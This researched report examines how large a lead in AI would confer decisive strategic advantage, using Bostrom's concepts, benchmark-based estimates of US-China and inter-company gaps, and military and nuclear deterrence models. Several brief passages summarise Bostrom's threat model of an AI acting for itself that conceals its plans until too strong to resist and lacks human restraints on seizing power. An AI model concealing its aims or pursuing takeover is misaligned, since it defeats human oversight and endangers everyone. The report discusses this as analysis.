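# How large a lead in AI would be decisive

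## What is a decisive lead, and who could hold one?

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence is an advantage so large that its holder could dominate its rivals. The idea has roots in philosophy and in the nuclear strategy of the early Cold War, and it has figured in American policy debate since about 2024. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whether the winner could dominate its rivals depends on how far ahead it was, and of whom. No one has observed a decisive lead in AI, so most estimates of how large it would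 have to be come from history, toy models or simulations.

The usual term for a decisive lead is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) coined in his book *Superintelligence*. An actor has it when the level of its "technological and other advantages" is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition as quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. This definition specifies the outcome but not how large the advantage must be. The size needed also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Because an AI could do terrible harm well short of world domination, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic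 AI Risk"*, introduced the weaker notion of a *major strategic advantage*, one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that acted too early and failed to take over, but killed hundreds of millions of people in the attempt, would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

A decisive advantage might lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. States could agree to form a singleton without any of them having a lead. But a lead is an obvious route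 to one, because an agency with a decisive technological edge could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage doesn't specify how long the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a stricter definition: the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. A brief window might be enough for an actor prepared to use it at once, but meeting the stricter definition also requires being able to counter every later challenger.

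### Being ahead, being able to dominate, and choosing to

People who talk about winning an AI race tend to conflate three claims: that an actor is ahead, that it could dominate the others, and that it would do so.

Great superiority often fails to produce control. Mateusz lists the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the far stronger side did not get the political result it fought for. He also lists a more extreme case, North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools, have violently resisted attempts at contact. The island is weak evidence about ability, though, because a modern state could presumably occupy it in a day and, as Mateusz concedes, outsiders have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, and they suggest that the margin needed depends on what the stronger party wants and how much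 it will sacrifice, and that destroying an opponent takes a smaller one than governing it.

The standard example of an actor that could have dominated but chose not to is the United States in the years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that senior officers advocated a preventive war and that President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. In the podcast interview summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts attribute US restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

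It is less clear that the United States had the ability. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The loss of a few more cities might not have broken it. If that is right, the American monopoly was a large lead but not a decisive advantage, which makes it a poor test of restraint.

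An AI acting for itself might not share human inhibitions. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the factors that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A machine that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent to that bet and would take any better one.

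Pimpale includes willingness in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one only if it has the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues its own development. This definition lowers the *required margin* (the size of advantage that would suffice) because the actor doesn't have to rule anyone. It only has to halt its rivals' development and continue its own, and Pimpale argues that such an actor will eventually dominate. But the definition also raises the margin, because a weapon that its owner would never use doesn't count. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a few who are immune, while a democratic government would not. Developing that weapon would therefore give a decisive advantage to the group but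 not to the government. The government would need a way to disarm its rivals that its leaders would be willing to order, which probably requires a wider technological gap.

This definition has a weakness, because a state's willingness to use a lead can change faster than technology. Patell and Guest observe that a state's aims shift as officials come and go, and that rivals may expect a government to grow more aggressive as it nears dominance. A lead that nobody in power would use could become decisive after an election, even if nobody's AI had changed. This is a good reason to treat ability and willingness separately, as Bostrom does.

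### The holder and the opponent

The leader could be a company, a state, a coalition or an AI acting for itself. Bostrom worried most about the AI. He suggests that a system without a decisive advantage might conceal its plans until it had grown too strong for anyone to resist. But an AI can hold a lead only if its copies act together. Grace points out that all the running copies of a system might outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people control them and use them for different ends, as happens with most technologies.

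A company can have the best AI in the world and still answer to a government. Grace, summarising Bostrom, distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, and adds that governments that anticipate what is coming may want to monitor such projects or take them over. A company that means to resist has to do so in secret. Pimpale gives the example of an AI laboratory's drone swarm, which is useful only while the state does not know about it.

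Most discussion of who could hold a decisive lead focuses on states, and foreign governments may not distinguish a state from its companies. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. A coalition could bring more resources than a single state. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, a plan that Mateusz quotes and doubts. Pimpale would count even an enforceable treaty for a joint AI project as a way to gain a decisive advantage, since it could give the leaders of the member countries one collectively, without a war. Coalitions can also break up. A participant in Grace's discussion remarked that a country that leaves a shared nuclear programme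 has to build its own reactors, whereas one that leaves a shared AI project may need only some stolen thumb drives. It would also need the computers to run what is on them.

How big the lead must be depends as much on the opponent as on the holder. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest contribution for Grace, estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Another participant objected that the team need not outweigh the whole world economy, only something like the world's armies. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that a dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to start seizing other people's. These figures are rough calculations about budgets, not measurements of AI. They also depend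 on the starting budget, so a project that already spent $100 billion would need an increase only one hundredth as large.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how advanced the rivals' own AI is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find it plausible that a very advanced system would be decisive against competitors who had only current AI, but not against competitors whose AI was slightly behind it. An advantage over one rival also may not extend to the others. Pimpale's standard in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* requires a state to be able to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return, so a country that could disarm China but not Russia would not meet it.

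### The terms for leads and what produces them

A lead in AI can be measured in time or in capability. The *time lead* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is the difference between what their systems can do at the same moment. The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap a given time lead produces, so a follower one year behind has nearly the same tools as the leader when progress is slow but is outclassed when it is very fast.

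*Compute* is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. A new training method that matches last year's model with half the compute is algorithmic progress by a factor of two. *Effective compute* is the quantity of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer with 10,000 chips and a method twice as efficient as its rival's has the same effective compute as that rival would have with 20,000 of the same chips.

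*Diffusion* is the spread of the leader's knowledge and technology to followers by publication, trade, imitation or theft. The Soviet atomic programme, for example, drew on data from Soviet spies. Diffusion reduces some parts of a lead faster than others, since a follower that learns of a better method may adopt it quickly but still has to buy or build its own chips.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its likely length is disputed. Bostrom, in the early essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought it might be "a matter of days rather than years". Pimpale expects months to years if AI continues to resemble today's large language models, which need lengthy training. The short estimates usually assume an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates. Bostrom argues that a faster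 takeoff turns the same time lead into a larger capability gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), finds it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

### What margin, and could anyone keep it?

How large a lead dominance would require is a separate question from whether anyone could build and keep one. Mateusz similarly distinguishes a theoretical thesis, that some achievable AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage, from a practical one, that the United States could get it under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. One can accept the theoretical thesis and reject the practical one.

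Christiano argues in his contribution to Grace's guide that anyone who expects a decisive lead in AI has to explain what makes AI unusual, because new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. Rendall and colleagues report two other reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power even if superintelligence planned it, and other analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

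MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a temporary lead in AI could give the leader permanent dominance if it used that lead to seize sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

The two questions also affect each other, because rivals can see a leader pulling ahead and respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nations which expect to fall behind may resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. A leader would then need a lead large enough to beat rivals who had anticipated it, and would have to protect its data centres until it reached that point.

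## How is a lead in AI measured, and how large are the leads now?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese AI models were six or seven months behind the best American ones on most estimates, while the leading American companies were usually only weeks apart. These figures come from tests of real systems, but they depend on which tests are used and how scores are converted into months, and they exclude unreleased models.

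Most tests of AI are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems that every model attempts. Each covers a narrow range of skill, so different models often lead on different benchmarks. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On a benchmark of business workflows, Carbon came first with 53.9%, more than 12 points ahead of Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Working out which company leads overall, and by how much, requires a way to combine the results.

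### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical framework, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

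expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Because the units are arbitrary, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places every other model relative to those two with a 90% interval.

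The formula also shows why a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models once they do well on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models at 145 and 150 on the index should score 48% and 72%. Models at 160 and 165 are just as far apart on the index, but they should score about 95.5% and 98.4%. Someone who saw only these last two scores would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up.

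The index gives each model a single number, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised system may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A lead in designing weapons or finding software flaws could therefore be much larger or smaller than the lead on the index.

### Task lengths and votes

The research organisation METR measures a model by its *time horizon*, a unit that has meaning outside the test. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that in December 2025 METR found a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a record at the time. At an 80% success rate, the figure fell to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So the clear lead Opus 4.5 had at 50% disappeared for users who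 needed it to succeed four times in five.

Time horizons are also imprecise for the most capable models. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The imprecision will get worse as models improve, unless somebody builds longer tasks and pays skilled people to do them for comparison.

Models can be compared head to head without a fixed set of problems. On Arena, a public website, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating for each model. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reproduces figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. If the ratings use the usual chess scale, a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

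Heffernan also gives this gap as 2.7%, but a percentage of a rating is meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted vote. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Readers may take such a figure to mean near parity, even though estimates of the time lag that autumn were about half a year.

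Votes probably also understate the differences that matter most for power. The blogger thezvi judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage lies in difficult, complex or long tasks. If most voters ask everyday questions, a large lead on hard problems will barely affect the rating.

### Turning points into months

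The highest score on the Epoch index has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Dividing the gap between two models' scores by that rate gives an approximate time lead. For example, the 2-point gap between the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in early September 2026 equals a lead of a little under two months.

The same gap also has an approximate equivalent in task length. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, as Epoch AI notes. At 14 points a year, that is one doubling about every four months. A follower four months behind is then about 5 points behind, and the leader's models can complete tasks about twice as long. Here are some other conversions at the same rates:

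| Gap on the index | Time lead | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.7 months | 1.3 times as long |
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 2 times as long |
| 8 points | 6.9 months | 3 times as long |
| 14 points | 12 months | 7 times as long |

These figures are calculated from two trends, either of which could change, but they give some idea of what a policy target would amount to. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with an interest in the matter, suggests that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. At these rates, American models could complete tasks between 7 and almost 50 times as long as Chinese models could.

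Raw benchmark scores are a much worse guide to how far ahead a model is in time. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Despite this 13-point gap, the two models were less than 4 points apart on the Epoch index, which is a lead of about three months.

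Lags are also hard to measure because models are released at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. The first is to compare the follower with the next weaker model that once held the record, which overstates the lag. The second is to use the next stronger record-holder, which understates it. The third is to fit smooth trend lines to both sides' scores.

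The measured lag depends on which earlier model the follower is compared with. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI had released a slightly weaker model, at 156.2, on 5 February, and a slightly stronger one, at 158.6, on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months behind counting from the stronger one. The record at the time was 162.5, and converting the 5.2-point gap into months also gives 4.4. A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a figure from the week of a major Chinese release will look smaller than one from a few months later.

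### Between companies

The leads between the top companies are the shortest. Epoch AI's published scores show that a new model took first place on the Epoch index 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In 8 of the 17 cases OpenAI replaced its own model, and it held first place for about four fifths of the period. Anthropic and Google each took first place from OpenAI twice before June 2026, and neither kept it longer than 12 weeks. This pattern fits a small and fairly persistent lead for OpenAI better than a race in which any company might be in front.

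In June 2026 Anthropic took first place again with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The following month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1. The two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which was stronger.

The other large American developers were much further back. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored higher than any model that Google, Meta or xAI had released, although its interval overlaps with those of their best models. Judging by released models, only two American companies were then ahead of China. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models.

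### Open-weight models behind closed ones

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The lag of open-weight models behind the leading models therefore shows roughly how long a capability stays exclusive to the companies that developed it. That lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI.

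Four months is probably too low. The same analysis found an average gap of 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and at 14 points a year it would take almost seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure is lower because Epoch used a lenient rule. It resampled its data many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

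The gap in points is uncertain because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In the data behind the May analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of that spring. In the edition Epoch published later in 2026, the same two models were 10.7 points apart, which added two and a half months to the measured lead even though neither model had changed.

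The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### China behind the United States

Epoch AI has also compared countries. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. To measure the gap on each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

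Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December) puts the lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December) puts it at six and a half. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk relies mainly on Epoch's average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also estimated six and a half months, but Heffernan reports that its analysis used the Epoch index too. The Chinese and open-weight lags also don't confirm each other, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. A systematic error in the index would affect all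 these estimates.

The little evidence from outside the index suggests that China's lag depends on the skill. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, according to Heffernan. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Both skills affect a country's power, so an average across them could overstate or understate the lag that matters.

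A lag in months also doesn't show what would happen if the leader stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities that Chinese companies owe to American models, chips and data from those they would have anyway. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, which is about twice the measured gap.

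### Why the true lead may differ from the measured one

Companies use some models only internally and release others only to a few chosen customers. Epoch AI has no data on the internal models for the benchmarks it runs itself. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, alongside the more widely available Fable 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Epoch had not scored any Mythos model by July.

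Release dates understate the lead if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. ChinaTalk argues that this is happening, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would bring the total to about nine. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check. A hidden lead could matter a great deal strategically, since rivals can't respond to an advantage they don't know about.

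Developers can also tune their models to score higher on well-known benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. According to Epoch AI, those models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. More aggressive tuning would make the measured gap between open and closed models smaller than the real one. Companies may also publish only their flattering results, and Epoch tries to offset this by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

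Finally, a score depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the problems to the model and manages its memory and tools. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's problems with a standard harness and 90% with one that its developer designed for it. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models. But a company that wanted to use its lead would use its best tools, so the higher score may be more relevant for judging what the leader could do.

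### What a gap is worth

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show how much power it gives the leader. Epoch AI cautions that although its scale is linear, other things people care about may not change linearly with index points. A five-point lead might make no strategic difference at one level of the index and a very large difference at another.

Cybersecurity is a plausible example. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the only such model could have exploited those bugs. 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equally good model within months, but a few months might be long enough to do serious damage. A lead of the same length a few years earlier, when no model could do this, would have been worth much less.

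Capability scores also leave out how much work an AI developer's customers or a country can get done with AI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on another combined index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), but Astra cost about 40% as much per task, so a customer with a fixed budget could get two and a half times as much work out of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run far more copies of an equally good model.

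A follower might also make better use of its AI systems, which a comparison of each side's best models would not show. Anthropic regards model intelligence as the most important front of the competition, but acknowledges that China could make up for slightly weaker systems by deploying them faster in its economy and security services.

In Washington, people told the researcher Zilan Qian that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes that how large a lead is enough depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks.

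## How much superiority does it take to win by force?

A lead in AI matters in war only through the military strength it produces. Nobody knows how much strength a given lead would produce, but simple mathematical models can estimate how much is needed to win. In these models, the required strength ranges from slightly less than the rival's to almost a thousand times the rival's, depending on the kind of contest and how sure of winning the leader has to be.

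### How the chance of winning depends on strength

Economists who study conflict use *contest success functions*, formulas that turn the strengths of two sides into an expected result. In a common one, the ratio contest, a side of strength a beats a side of strength b with probability

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m describes how decisive superiority is. At m = 0, each side wins half the time, regardless of strength. A side twice as strong as its rival wins 67% of the time at m = 1, 80% at m = 2 and 94% at m = 4. If m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, even if its margin is small.

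By the same formula, a leader that wants a probability p of winning must be (p / (1 − p))^(1/m) times as strong as its rival. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the leader needs 9 times the rival's strength at m = 1, 3 times at m = 2, and about 1.7 times at m = 4.

| Chance of winning | Strength needed at m = 1 | At m = 2 | At m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
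| 90% | 9 times | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 99 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 99.9% | 999 times | 32 times | 5.6 times |

Unless m is high, a leader needs a very large advantage to be nearly certain of winning. It might attack with three times its rival's strength if it could survive a defeat, but want thirty times if defeat would destroy it. Nobody has measured m for a war fought with advanced AI, and misjudging it could matter more than misjudging the size of the lead.

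Rivals can also combine. Suppose that m = 2 and the leader is three times as strong as each of several equal rivals. It has a 90% chance of beating one of them, but 69% against two fighting together, 50% against three and 36% against four. To have a 90% chance against three, it would have to be nine times as strong as each. A higher m doesn't help the leader against a coalition stronger than itself, because it makes the coalition's superiority more decisive. At m = 4, the leader's chance against four rivals falls to 24%. The leader does better if it can fight its rivals one at a time. At m = 2, it would beat three in a row 73% of the time if it lost no strength along the way.

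### Elo ratings for states

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies Elo ratings, which rank chess players, to states' ability to wage war. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1.

Kokotajlo suggests that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that Poland was probably at least 400 above Luxembourg. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them a 15% chance of winning. He also guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He argues from comparisons like this that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world conquest in the industrial era.

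Elo ratings express the ratio contest on a logarithmic scale. A state s times as strong as its rival leads by 400 × m × log₁₀(s) points, so doubling a state's strength adds 120 points at m = 1 and 241 at m = 2. If three equal rivals join forces, they gain 382 points at m = 2, so a state that led each of them by 400 points leads the coalition by only 18.

Kokotajlo's ratings are guesses, and he says that he is no historian. Chess ratings come from many games between the same players, whereas states fight few wars and no two are the same. The scale also assumes a consistent ranking, in which anyone who usually beats the second-best player also usually beats the third-best. Military power doesn't necessarily work that way. For example, a naval power might be able to defeat an island state that had beaten a land power, but not the land power itself.

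On coalitions, Kokotajlo replies that rivals will find it harder to pool AI research than to run a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. The first point is weak where force is concerned, because allies can fight together without sharing research.

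### Numbers and quality

AI could give a leader better weapons or more of them, and the two are not equally valuable. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester analysed a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit and destroys enemies at a constant rate. A larger force benefits twice, because it has more units firing and because the enemy's fire is spread over more targets. Its strength is therefore

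strength = quality × number²

where quality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. The side with the greater strength wins, and the strength of its survivors is the difference between the two.

Suppose 300 tanks meet 100 tanks of the same quality. Their strengths are 90,000 and 10,000, so the larger force ends the battle with a strength of 80,000, or 283 tanks. It has lost 17 tanks while destroying 100. The smaller force would need tanks of nine times the quality to fight to a draw.

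The square law makes coalitions even more dangerous to a leader. Suppose a leader has 100 units and faces three rivals with 100 inferior units each. If the rivals fight one after another, each battle reduces the leader's strength by 10,000 points, and the leader needs units three times as good as theirs to match all three. If the rivals fight together, it needs units nine times as good.

Under the square law, doubling the number of drones is worth as much as quadrupling the quality of each, so a follower in AI with somewhat worse software and much larger factories could beat the leader. But the law applies only if all units can fight at once. In a narrow pass, where each unit can engage only one opponent, strength is quality times number, so a side outnumbered three to one needs three times the quality to match its opponent.

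### Where these models fail

Lanchester's law leaves out surprise, terrain, supplies and morale, and always predicts the same winner for the same forces. The ratio contest allows for luck but reduces everything else to one number for each side. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on wars between unequal powers, argues that broad measures of national power are poor predictors of the outcome of particular conflicts. It examines the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, in which outmatched powers won or forced a stalemate. It attributes these results to factors such as military doctrine, readiness and the ability to project power over a distance. These cases are all upsets, so they don't show how often the weaker side wins.

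The formulas also omit what the winner would lose in the war and what happens afterwards, so a state could have a 90% chance of victory and still prefer peace. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers "wonder-weapons" that AGI might produce, such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent. It predicts that they would bring a significant advantage, but would not remove the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military capability into the political outcomes they want.

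### When attack and defence both grow

In a ratio contest, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of their forces, so it stays the same if both sides double their forces. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that in other contests the margin needed to win depends on how much the two sides have invested.

The first model describes a ground invasion. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point where it tries to break through. But the attacker chooses that point, while a defender that doesn't know where the attack will come has to guard the whole front. Also, only so many troops can usefully fit in one place.

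For illustration, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a front with 10 possible points of attack, at which the attacker needs twice the defender's local force. One unit is the largest force that fits at a single point. The defender spreads its force evenly, and the attacker fills as many points as it can. These are the forces that the attacker needs for one unit to get through, calculated from their formula:

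| Defender's total force | Attacker's total force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | No force is enough | – |

As both sides' forces grow, the margin the attacker needs first falls, because a thinly spread defender leaves gaps, and then rises. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker would need more than one unit at a point to break through, but only one fits. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They illustrate it with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies made Germany spread its troops by deceiving it about where they would land. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have been able to guard every plausible beach.

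Their second model is about *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N zero days. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 zero days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. AI that helps both sides search should therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' AI tools tended to find the same flaws.

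In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that power grids and water systems often run for years with known flaws unrepaired, because operators can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. For such systems the defender's advantage might come very late, if at all.

Missile defence may never reach the point at which equal increases in missiles and interceptors favour the defender. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile, then 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce one hit on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could launch enough interceptors to close every gap, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover and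 coordinate, but they call this far from certain.

So the margin a leader needs can change while its lead stays the same, because progress in AI has enlarged both sides' forces. The transition may also be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that still break out are large. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less damaging.

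### Why nuclear weapons raise the margin

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. In a ratio contest with m = 2, a 15-fold advantage gives a 99.6% chance of winning. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy draws on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who argued that contests between nuclear powers depend more on which side is willing to run the greater risk than on the balance of power.

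This protection lasts as long as a state has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider nuclear deterrence a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. To avoid retaliation, a state leading in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, prevent their launch or intercept them.

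Destroying most of the weapons is not enough. Winter-Levy notes that a single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or 37%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, since one false assumption about how the rival hides its forces could spoil the attack on many launchers at once. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust an untested estimate.

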